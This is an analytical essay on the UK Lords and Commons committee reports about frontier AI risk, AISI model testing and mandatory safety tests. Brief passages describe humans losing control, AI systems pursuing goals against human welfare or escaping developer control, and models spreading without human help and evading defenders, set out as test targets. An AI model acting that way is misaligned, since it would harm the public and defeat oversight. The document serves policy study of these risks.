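The committee could have made a better argument with facts already in the chapter. A catastrophe requires not only a capable model but also someone who wants to cause it, has the materials and skills, and gets past the defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a sufficiently capable model within three years, a 10% chance that a competent group then tries to use it, and a 20% chance that the attempt kills more than 1,000 people. The overall chance is 1%, so "not likely" would be correct despite the 50% chance of a dangerous model. The committee did not set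 out the steps this way, and McLean's evidence suggests that it could not have filled in the numbers, because nobody had described the steps to a disaster.

### Were concerns about extinction "exaggerated"?

In the committee's basic existential scenario, governments and companies gradually integrate extremely intelligent systems into important functions to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and humans then lose control. This might happen because people hand over decisions to systems they no longer understand, because the systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, or both. For scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 billion to 5 billion deaths from nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological event that caused extinction.

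The committee based its forecasts for existential risk on opinion, including the testimony of Blunsom and Russell. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those such a risk would require. Some surveys of people in the industry put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 at 10%, while other respondents thought it unlikely. If losing control requires human-level intelligence, the chance of extinction by 2035 must be lower than 10%, which supports the committee's ten-year forecast. The forecast fits less well with Russell's report that some of his colleagues thought there might be only five years left to prepare.

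The committee's phrases are also hard to turn into numbers. British intelligence analysts use a standard vocabulary in which "almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and a "remote chance" about 5% or less. The committee used all three phrases but did not say whether it was following that standard. It probably was not, at least not strictly, because under that standard an event that is "highly likely" not to happen within a decade still has a 10% to 20% chance of happening, which is well above remote.

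The executive summary is harsher than the chapter on wider concerns about existential risk, calling them "exaggerated" and saying that they must not distract policymakers. In paragraph 155, the committee hoped that these concerns would decline as understanding grew and responsible development increased. It wrote that the government had "a duty to monitor all eventualities", though this should not distract it from opportunities and more limited immediate risks. The summary omits both that duty and the acknowledgement in paragraph 154 that the possibility of existential risk and its timing still worried some experts.

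The chapter does not support the summary's claim that other people's concerns about existential risk are "exaggerated". Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction by 2060 can accept every forecast in paragraph 155. The committee offered no evidence about the period after the first ten years, which it would have needed to show that such a person was exaggerating. By contrast, the summary makes the missing warning indicators sound more urgent than the chapter does. It says that this blind spot "requires immediate attention", while paragraph 141 says that it deserves "sober consideration". Ministers and journalists are more likely to read the summary than paragraph 155, so they may have taken away a stronger message on both points than the committee's conclusions contained.

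The short forecast period also matters for policy. A lawyer told the committee that the European Union's AI legislation, begun in 2019, would not take effect until around 2025. At that speed, a government that waits until a danger is three years away will legislate too late.

### Why it wanted warning indicators anyway

The committee could think a catastrophe improbable and still want to prepare for one without contradicting itself. Terrorists killed about five people a year in England and Wales over the 18 years it cited, or about 15 every three years. A 1.5% chance, over three years, of an event that kills 1,000 people also has an expected toll of 15. Most people would call a 1.5% chance "not likely", but few would say the government should ignore it.

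The lack of indicators, which McLean had confirmed, also makes the forecast less reliable. Without them, a quiet period could mean that the danger is remote or that nobody knows where to look. The committee described this as an "intelligence blind spot" and wrote that there was "no cause for panic".

In paragraph 142 the committee asked AISI to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of "engineering pathways to catastrophic risk" and of warning indicators. An engineering pathway describes each step that would have to succeed. For a destructive cyber attack, the steps might be finding an unknown flaw, writing code to exploit it, spreading without human help and evading the defenders. Evaluators could test models on each step, and a model that suddenly succeeded at spreading without human help would be a warning even if it still failed to evade the defenders. The committee also wanted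 plans for mitigations that could expand as the danger grew, and options for encouraging developers to build systems that are safe by design.

### Mandatory tests for the riskiest models

Chapter 7 of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report contains its strongest recommendation on severe risk. In June 2023 the Prime Minister announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models, and more pledges followed at the AI Safety Summit in November. A US executive order issued that October went further by requiring developers to share safety test information before releasing the most powerful systems. The committee welcomed the British pledges but thought it "naïve" to believe that voluntary agreements would be enough in the long term.

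Its first reason was that companies change. The recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown that executives who make promises to ministers can leave suddenly, and their successors may disagree with them. Twenty-five years of lawsuits and controversy around technology firms also suggested that the companies' good relations with government would not last. Dangerous models might also come from countries where Britain could not rely on goodwill, and Camrose acknowledged that there were no testing agreements with Chinese firms.

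The committee also thought ministers lacked the power to act on a bad result. It found no clear way to make a company follow the government's safety recommendations before release. After release, there were few ways to order a developer to withdraw a model or a website to stop hosting it. Camrose suggested that a developer might face a sanction for breaking some existing rule. The Health and Safety Executive and similar bodies had comparable powers, but Parliament had not designed those powers for a technology used in every sector.

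In paragraph 219, the committee recommends that the government develop mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". AISI would design the tests with industry, regulators and civil society. Developers would have to share the results with the government, and with regulators where appropriate. Ministers would need clearly defined powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, and order recalls or take-downs if there was "a credible threat to public safety".

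The committee acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which models the rules would cover. The government could use a model's size, computing power, cost, general ability or ability in one dangerous field. The committee thought capability was probably the most important measure and also the most challenging. It preferred a combination of measures that would change with the technology. Adriano Koshiyama, chief executive of the audit firm Holistic AI, warned that it would also be hard to agree on the standard for passing. The people able to build safeguards work for the developer, while its customers face most of the legal and social consequences of failure.

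These difficulties explain why the committee asked the government to "develop" tests and set no date for making them compulsory. A law requiring developers to pass a test in 2024 would have needed a reliable test, and according to the evidence from OpenAI and McLean, the science was immature. AISI's founding paper had also said that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. To use a power to suspend a release, somebody must decide what result is bad enough to justify suspending it.

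The recommendation leaves two problems unresolved. The committee wanted strong powers over developers but concluded in chapter 6 that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not yet appropriate. A short law covering only the riskiest models could reconcile these positions, though the committee did not say so. The committee's argument about Chinese firms is also weaker than it looks. A British law could keep a foreign model out of the UK market and remove it from some websites, but it could not make a developer with no business in Britain submit the model for testing, or retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

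### Too much attention to safety?

The same committee accused the government of "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The law firm Burges Salmon quoted the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, as warning against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks". Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, also summarised the report as criticising a disproportionate emphasis on safety.

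The charge rested mainly on changes the government made between April and November 2023. In April, ministers asked the Foundation Model Taskforce to build national AI capabilities and encourage adoption as well as work on safety. By November it had become AISI, which concentrated on safety, and its other tasks had gone to policy teams in the department. In between, the government disbanded two advisory groups with wider remits, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Camrose said this was for the sake of agility. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023, considered safety important but thought the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel" of safety and security risks.

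The committee also found that support for ordinary regulation had been slow. In March 2023 the government had promised central teams to help existing regulators with AI, but regulators who gave evidence in November did not seem to know what had happened to those teams. The committee attributed the delay to the government's choice of priorities. It wanted AISI to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers, and it argued that Britain needed successful AI companies and universities to supply safety researchers.

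The charge of imbalance applies more to ministers' attention and speeches than to their budgets. The committee recorded that the government had announced £900 million and then £500 million for computing power, much more than the roughly £400 million planned for AISI up to 2030. McLean told it that the work remained balanced regardless of the public rhetoric, and Camrose conceded that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

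The committee's position reflected a worry about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The committee thought this could occur through lobbying, or because officials without technical knowledge relied on a small pool of experts from companies. It noted concern that views focused narrowly on catastrophic risk, often from people who had developed the models, dominated the safety debate. If such warnings led to expensive rules, the largest companies could afford to comply, but their smaller rivals might not.

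The committee proposed that officials measure how new rules affect competition, invite outside criticism of their policies, and consult publicly on proposed benchmarks. It also asked for more openness about conflicts of interest in senior AI posts, citing Hogarth's investments, though it said there was no sign that these had influenced government policy.

Warnings about regulatory capture can also serve commercial interests. One of the strongest came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, which objected to "speculative claims of AI risk". If a company profits from a warning, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the warning false. Concern about capture complicates the committee's testing plan, because the committee reported that large technology firms had led many of the calls for more testing. It responded by limiting the tests to the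 riskiest models and insisting that the tests impose no "undue market barriers", especially on developers of open models.

### The peers' debate

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell thought the overall assessment was still sound. She called for better early warning indicators and supported tests for the largest and riskiest models, but said "the greatest danger" was failing to seize the opportunities. Two other committee members also spoke. Baroness Wheatcroft warned against letting a climate of fear develop, and Lord Kamall argued that much of what people call AI does not yet have real intelligence. He worried more about careless use of unreliable systems in healthcare, where a bad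 automated decision could be fatal.

The strongest argument for the committee's balance is that its recommendations covered both current harms and rarer disasters. It put current harms first because the police, the NHS and election officials needed help with them immediately. For the rarer disasters it proposed indicators, compulsory tests and emergency powers, which would be useful whether or not its forecast was right. Following all of this advice would have prepared ministers for a catastrophe better than more discussion alone.

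Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer who was not on the committee, disagreed with its assessment. He took the fact that only seven of its report's 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk as a sign that the committee was not very worried. Referring to paragraph 155, he said he was "not happy to rely on hope". He argued that a three-year forecast did not reassure people who expected to live longer. Because nobody gets a second chance after extinction, he thought even a very low probability justified paying for protection, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

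Strasburger's count is correct but leaves out the related sections on catastrophic risk, uncontrolled spread and mandatory testing, which add another 30 paragraphs and bring the total to about one in seven paragraphs. His point about hope is harder to answer. In the section on existential risk, the committee did not recommend any specific action on loss of control, whereas in the section on catastrophic risk it asked AISI for pathways and indicators. Some of that work would help with both kinds of risk. But Strasburger did not cite any test either. He relied on the astronomer Lord Rees and on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had told him that humans might lose control of the technology.

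Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said that the risk "needs a regulatory response". He compared AI with medicine and defence, where governments impose safeguards during development. The committee took a similar position on testing, but Knight applied the argument to extinction, which the committee had told ministers not to be distracted by.

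Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a member throughout the inquiry, told peers that he had disagreed with its approach from the beginning. According to Hansard, he said that Wooldridge, the specialist adviser, had urged members at the outset to keep a positive focus and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths had dissented, partly because of his conversations with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. If his recollection is right, Wooldridge advised members to emphasise the benefits before they had weighed the evidence on catastrophic risk. Griffiths did not claim that this had changed any particular conclusion.

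Lord Vallance, the science minister, responded on existential risk by citing experts who disagreed with one another. Yann LeCun of Meta had called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way. Vallance said that the government's central AI risk function would in the long term have to consider whether and when "autonomous harm" might emerge. He defended voluntary rather than compulsory testing, but promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

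## What did the Commons science committee hear and conclude about frontier risk?

The Commons science committee opened its inquiry on 20 October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It set out to examine how AI affected society and the economy, whether and how the government should regulate it, and what ministers were proposing. By the following summer, the inquiry had expanded to cover dangerous capabilities and human extinction. Greg Clark, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister, chaired the committee throughout. It heard 24 witnesses before its interim report and 33 by the end of the inquiry.

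### The twelve challenges

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), begins with a paragraph that the committee asked ChatGPT to write. Members thought it captured some key themes but showed that the technology was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working. The report lists twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet. In May 2024 the committee proposed an answer to each, calling its answers a "starter for ten".

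| Challenge | Problem, August 2023 | Proposed answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable biases | Developers and users of AI must reduce bias, not just admit it |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | Data protection must keep pace and strike the right balance |
| Misrepresentation | People can fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character | Hold accountable those who do it or let it go unchallenged |
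| Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets needed | Treat responsible access to data as essential to competition |
| Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Widen access to it |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this and check the outputs |
| Open source | Open code may help innovation; closed code may make harms easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is diverse and competitive enough |
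| Copyright | Some models use other people's work | Broker a licensing framework for training data |
| Liability | Responsibility is unclear when third parties use AI to do harm | Government and regulators can help to settle it, as well as courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely mainly on education |
| International coordination | Governance must be an international undertaking | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable |
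| Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | Do not ignore it, but focus mainly on the here and now |

The black box and existential challenges are the most relevant to testing. The open-source challenge is also relevant, because the committee noted that OpenAI had declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore had to trust OpenAI's account of GPT-4's dangers or test the model themselves.

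### Models that nobody can inspect

A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the committee that the challenge was how far an AI should be able to explain itself. The law firm Burges Salmon said in written evidence that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. If so, the most capable models will also be the hardest to check by inspection.

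Other witnesses disagreed about whether AI models had to be opaque. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery company Exscientia, said that his firm's models were not black boxes, because its scientists could connect a prediction to the data behind it. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, called the idea that future models would inevitably be opaque "a counsel of despair" and wanted society to demand more transparency. Adrian Joseph of BT Group called the human brain "the ultimate black box". Researchers and doctors in Birmingham wrote that parts of medicine were fairly opaque too, and that explainability should not be an absolute requirement for a treatment that had proved safe and effective.

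The interim report presented these views without choosing between them. By May 2024 the committee had moved towards the Birmingham position. In its final report, it concluded that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable" and that policymakers should concentrate on "interrogating and verifying their outputs". It called this lack of explainability perhaps the most far-reaching of all the challenges, because most public policy depends on being able to see why somebody made a decision.

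This conclusion makes testing much more important, and it is sensible if the tests are good. Doctors can accept a drug they do not fully understand because large trials have shown what it does to patients. McLean had told the Lords committee that AI tests were nowhere near that standard.

Testing outputs also has a statistical limit. If testers send 300 dangerous requests to a chatbot and it refuses every one, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if criminals sent 10,000 similar requests, about 100 might succeed. Criminals would probably succeed more often, because they would search for wording that defeats the safeguards.

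The committee had seen one example of an independent test of outputs informing a political argument. The National Physical Laboratory had evaluated the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software. Tony Mansfield, a scientist there, explained that the results depended on the threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. At low thresholds, the software began to show a bias against black people. Mansfield believed the police had not been using those settings, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the police had set the threshold as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018, and that the bias was statistically significant below 0.6.

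The test narrowed the dispute to a question that someone could answer from police records, though it did not end it. When the committee discussed existential risk in its interim report, it had no comparable measurement for the two sides to debate.

### The existential challenge

The committee drew on the following people and documents when it discussed whether AI threatened human life.

| Source | View | How the committee obtained it |
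|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, Taskforce chair | "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it | *Financial Times* article |
| Matt Clifford, government adviser | Models two years away could help to kill many people, though not everyone | Interview reported by *The Times* |
| Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, researchers | AI could lead to new biological or chemical weapons, accidental escalation or weaker nuclear deterrence | Written submission |
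| Michael Osborne | Predictions of extinction could come true; nuclear arms control is a possible model | Hearing |
| Michael Cohen, Osborne's co-researcher | Countries would stop racing if they all understood the danger | Hearing |
| Lord Sedwill, former National Security Adviser | AI is the future of defence, but will not change military doctrine as nuclear weapons did | Hearing of a different committee |
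| Government white paper on AI | Existential risks are "high impact but low probability" | Published policy |
| Joelle Pineau, Meta | Focusing on human-level AI prevents rational discussion of other outcomes | *MIT Technology Review* newsletter |
| Will Douglas Heaven, journalist | "If something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is" | *MIT Technology Review* newsletter |

Osborne, Cohen and the two researchers who sent the submission were the only people in the table who gave evidence to this inquiry. The committee took most of the other quotations from the press, so members had not questioned those people about their reasons. The two most alarming quotations came from men the government had appointed to work on AI. The sceptical quotations from Pineau and Heaven were about the quality of the debate, and neither offered evidence that the danger was small.

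Cohen made an argument about incentives, asking the committee to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. If every country understood what the button did, there would be no space race to reach it. But a government that thinks the button might deliver dominance, or that a rival believes it will, still has a reason to go to Mars. Convincing tests could help to create that shared understanding, although the committee did not connect testing with Cohen's argument.

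The committee did not take a side on whether the risks were realistic. It noted the disagreement and wrote that "if that is a possibility" then governance needed to provide protections for national security. This avoided estimating a probability, but almost any imaginable danger would meet that standard. National security protections could help against a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon, but they are not an obvious answer to a system that escapes its developer's control.

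Earlier in the same report, the committee was more dismissive, writing that people should not view AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Osborne had told members that existing models were "very far from human-level intelligence". But he also said that the technology had repeatedly far exceeded reasonable expectations, and that "predicting the future is a mug's game". His evidence supports the committee's view as a description of 2023 models better than as a general statement about what AI is.

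The interim report was much firmer on legislation. The committee wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would set out the government's plans for the next session of Parliament. It warned that a new law might otherwise have to wait until late 2025. In its press notice, republished by Wired-Gov, the committee pointed to the EU's data protection rules, which other countries found difficult to depart from once they were established.

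### What the Bletchley summit had agreed

The King's Speech on 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. The next day the committee questioned Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies. Clifford was days away from returning to his job investing in technology start-ups.

Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023 that this was the calm before the storm (*Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models they would release in 2024, and said that even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do. He thought the risk from existing models was "relatively low". Nobody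 asked him about his warning, five months earlier, that models might help kill many people within two years.

Clifford said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly by itself but with a few outside contractors. He thought this was responsible but would not be enough in future, because private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. He added that OpenAI had no serious competitor at the time, whereas every month spent testing the next model would be a month without customers using it.

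Nine developers had agreed at the summit to work with the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. National security agencies would take part in the tests. China signed the summit's general declaration but was not invited to join the testing agreement. Clifford said this was because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

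Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access. They had not. Clifford said that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government had not asked for the model weights, which would let testers run and alter a model themselves. It held that testers should have a model in the form the public would receive, so they would test a chatbot as a chatbot but would need the full model if the company planned to let anyone download it.

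This principle works well for checking a finished product but less well for finding out what a model can do, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information. A criminal who gets past the refusals, or a foreign state that steals the weights, would have access to more than the testers had. Clifford presented public access as the minimum, and AISI's researchers later worked with many of the public restrictions removed.

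Another MP, Stephen Metcalfe, asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests and pass the knowledge on to an attacker. Clifford replied that the access agreements included "logging-free access", which meant companies would not use the testers' questions in any future model.

Clifford hoped the agreement would begin to create common standards for declaring a model safe before its release. Six days earlier, AISI's founding paper had said the institute would not label any system safe.

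### Was AISI ready?

Mian gave three reasons for creating AISI: companies were under commercial pressure to release models quickly, they should not be the judges of their own models, and the science of evaluation was so new that it needed public money. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AISI had £100 million for that financial year and the next.

Butler asked whether it was fully up and running. Mian first said "in many ways" it was. When she asked again, he said he "would not say that it is fully operational", and then that it was in the sense that it was already informing discussions and policy. Its researchers had presented early findings at each of the summit's round tables on safety, but other scientists had not reviewed much of this work.

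Clifford described one of the presentations, in which researchers had varied the clues to a user's social class in a request. The model gave less ambitious advice when the clues suggested that the user was working class. This finding about bias was the only result from AISI's own tests that either witness described. Clifford did not name the model or say how large the sample was or how much the advice had changed, so MPs could not tell how serious the problem was.

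Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, in private if necessary. Mian said he would come back with an answer. Five weeks later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, invited members to see AISI's demonstrations in private in the new year. The final report's chapter on AISI does not mention any demonstration.

### "Both at the same time"

Clark spent much of the November hearing asking about the harms that AI was already causing. He told Mian that nobody doubted the value of the work on frontier models, but that there were also "here-and-now risks" and the government needed to "do both at the same time". Without arguing that frontier risks were exaggerated, he complained that the government had put its energy into them while assuming that existing regulators could handle current harms.

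Clark gave the example of the approaching general election and asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop faked recordings and videos from disrupting it. Mian did not know, and said the department would deal with the question in its response to the white paper consultation. Clark also pointed out that public bodies had filed only six reports under a voluntary scheme for disclosing how they used algorithms. The White House, by contrast, was already drafting detailed requirements for US government agencies, covering uses such as predicting reoffending and screening tenants.

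Mian said ministers had not seen evidence that regulators lacked powers. Clark thought it would be a "bizarre" coincidence if a technology that had changed so quickly had not created a gap in any regulator's powers. Clifford gave the best defence of the government's view, saying that outside the most advanced general-purpose models, AI mostly made existing problems larger. A regulator that can act against a doctored photograph can also act against an AI-generated one, so it may need more staff and skills but not a new law. Clark accepted that this might be true but wanted the government to check.

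When Clark raised the subject again in December, Donelan said that officials were looking at gaps all the time but had not carried out the analysis "as formally" as he was suggesting. Ministers were therefore asking for evidence before they would legislate, but had not searched for it systematically.

### Waiting for the tests before legislating

Donelan and Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant in her department, gave evidence on 13 December. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for that day records Donelan saying that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI but that Britain should not rush. She said the next models would arrive within six months, while passing a law took about a year. Testing could begin sooner, she said, and the results would help the government understand the risks it was legislating for.

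Donelan's argument for waiting is reasonable for rules on frontier models, since a law based on a poor understanding of them might target the wrong thing. But the same timing problem will recur with each new generation of models, so the argument by itself is not enough to determine when ministers should stop waiting. It also does not explain why there was no one-clause bill requiring existing regulators to have regard to the government's own AI principles, which is what Clark had asked. The white paper had said ministers expected to introduce that duty, and it did not depend on any test of a frontier model. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone.

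The committee was no longer united on legislation. Metcalfe, who had been a member when it called for a bill in August, said he was pleased that the government had not introduced one. He thought the people demanding legislation could not say what it should contain.

Donelan told MPs that AISI was in a position to evaluate the next generation of models. The companies had not finished those models, so AISI had not yet evaluated any of them, but it had evaluated some earlier ones. She gave no results. She was predicting that AISI's staff and methods would be adequate and that the companies would cooperate.

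Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked about conflicts of interest at AISI. Munby said she had personally gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him. Hogarth, who was unpaid, had agreed to sell those within AISI's scope at their value on the day he was appointed, so he could not profit from what he learned in the job. The department did not plan to publish a running account of the sales, partly because it might affect the companies' share prices, so the public could not check whether this apparently strict arrangement was followed. Long Bailey concluded that MPs "just have to take your word for it", and Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked.

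Graham Stringer, also Labour, said most people the committee met on its September visit to the United States had seemed relaxed about AI. But academics at Harvard and elsewhere were worried, less about the technology than about the "small number of very clever people" who controlled it and, in their view, had little regard for democracy. Donelan rejected this and pointed to the companies' voluntary agreement to testing at Bletchley. Clark was less convinced, saying "they would say that, wouldn't they?" He was concerned that large companies might welcome safety rules that made it harder for smaller competitors to catch up.

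### What the final report said about AISI and its tests

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, the *Third Report* (2024), on 28 May 2024. Members praised AISI for quickly assembling an "impressive and growing team" and thought it had played a decisive role in shaping Britain's approach to regulation, even though it was not a regulator. They were concerned by reports that it had failed to get access to unreleased models.

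AISI published its first results on 20 May, three days before the committee agreed the text of its report. The committee's report notes that AISI had evaluated five publicly available models and cites the results, but does not say what the tests found. Neither the chapter on AISI nor the chapter on when to legislate contains findings about what any model could do. The committee praised AISI's recruitment and influence but did not assess the quality of its testing.

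The test results the committee did use elsewhere were about everyday products, such as a trial chatbot for the government's website that it reported had not been accurate enough. It relied on expert judgement about cyber attacks. NCC Group, the security firm that had also advised the Lords committee, said AI was lowering the barrier to entry into cybercrime. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks in the near term.

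The committee made its strongest demands for testing on bias, the most familiar harm. It said the government and regulators should require organisations to submit AI tools to "robust, independent testing" for bias before using them. In its chapters on AISI and legislation, it did not call for similar compulsory tests of frontier models. Under these proposals, a company that wanted to use AI to sort job applications could face a mandatory test, while the developer of the underlying model would still be following a voluntary agreement on the most extreme risks.

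The final report also reflected Clark's concern about the balance between present and future harms. The government had offered £10 million to help regulators deal with AI, a tenth of what AISI was receiving over two years. The committee calculated that if 14 regulators shared the money equally, each would get about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. It called the sum "clearly insufficient" and suggested a levy on the industry.

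### When to legislate

The committee said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing laws and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, but it no longer asked for an immediate bill. In February 2024, ministers had similarly promised to act if they were not confident that companies would keep their commitments and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

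The committee also asked the government to set out the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as measures of a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. Ministers would then report to Parliament every quarter on whether the criteria had been met. This could have made the promise easier to enforce. For example, if one criterion were that AISI finds a model enables novices to complete most steps of a serious cyber attack, MPs could ask a minister whether that had happened, which is a much easier question to pursue than whether existing measures are "adequate".

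The committee did not propose any thresholds of its own, so the value of the idea depended on the government's response. Parliament dissolved two days after the report appeared, which ended the committee, according to PPA's *New report*. The response, published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), came only on 10 January 2025, after a change of government.

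### Extreme risk in the two reports

On the existential challenge, the committee concluded that the risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should focus mainly on the here and now. The Lords committee had similar priorities, but it defined a catastrophe by deaths and cost, gave forecasts for three and ten years, and asked for compulsory tests of the riskiest models. The Commons committee set no threshold or period for its conclusion, which makes it harder to prove wrong but less useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention. Its advantage was its proposal for legislative triggers, under which ministers would say in advance which developments would lead them to change the law. The Lords wanted AISI to identify warning indicators of catastrophic risk. Neither committee knew what level of capability should count as a warning or had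 used an AISI test result to find out.

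## Did AISI get access to the models, and did ministers make testing compulsory?

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Since 2023, developers have let it test some of the world's most capable models before release, although in September 2026 Anthropic withheld one. Labour ministers have promised binding rules for developers since they took office in 2024, but by the start of December 2026 they had not made testing compulsory.

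### What the developers had promised

The nine developers that agreed to testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The Commons science committee's footnote lists ten because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. In its final report, published in May 2024, the committee recorded no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing period and no penalty for releasing a model untested, so a company could have given AISI two days of access to a chatbot and claimed to have kept its commitment.

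Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, made the agreement sound firmer. She called it a "landmark agreement" at least three times in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript for 13 December 2023, although no new model was yet ready to try it on.

Donelan had also asked developers to adopt, at a minimum, "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The committee listed seven developers that had published safety policies before the summit. The list does not include Mistral AI or xAI, which joined the testing agreement.

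### The "major concern" of May 2024

AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing. It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, considering the computing power used in training and how many people were likely to have access. In April it announced a partnership with its American counterpart, including at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. On 20 May it published results for five models that were already public. Testing a released model can still help its developer fix a flaw, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

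On 17 April an MP asked Donelan which models AISI would test before release, and she did not confirm any. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI early access, to its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so.

The Commons science committee called the reported difficulties "a major concern", but only "if accurate". It was right to add that condition, because its evidence was the Politico article and Donelan's failure to name a model. The chapter on AISI cites nothing from the four developers, and the committee had no document showing that any of them had refused access. A developer that had "yet to grant access" might have been refusing, negotiating terms or still training its next model.

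It asked the government to settle the question by disclosing:

- which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found;
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change;
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, and its justification.

The question about changes was the most useful of these because the answer would have shown whether testing made any difference. AISI could have had access to every model and still achieved little if developers ignored its findings.

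In the press notice that Wired-Gov republished, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said that Bletchley had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models". This was less cautious than his committee's report, which called it a "reported agreement". He wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that did not comply. Publicity was the only penalty available without a new law, and it would have worked best on companies that advertise their concern for safety.

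A week before the report appeared, 16 developers made eight further commitments at a summit in Seoul. The committee said these were meant to ensure that companies managed severe risks, could be held accountable for doing so, and were suitably open with outsiders, including governments. These aims do not amount to a promise to let AISI test a model.

### What ministers replied

The Lords committee got its answer first. On 6 February 2024, four days after the peers' report, ministers had made their conditional promise to legislate. Donelan wrote to the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, on 17 April. On 2 May the committee published that letter, the formal government response and Stowell's reply. Donelan wrote again on 16 May, according to UK Parliament, two weeks before Parliament dissolved. The Conservative government left office without introducing the compulsory tests for high-risk models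 that the peers had recommended.

After the election, Stowell wrote again on 29 October to Sarah Munby, who was still the department's most senior official. Lord Vallance set out the new government's position in the Lords debate three weeks later, defending voluntary testing but promising binding requirements for the few companies at the frontier. Those positions are compatible if the requirements were to cover something other than testing, such as reporting accidents, or if ministers planned to make the tests compulsory later.

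The government responded to the Commons committee on 10 January 2025, 227 days after the committee's report. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* explained that the consultation would cover how the law should define those models.

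That went further than the committee, which had only asked the next government to be ready to legislate, but ministers gave no date for a bill.

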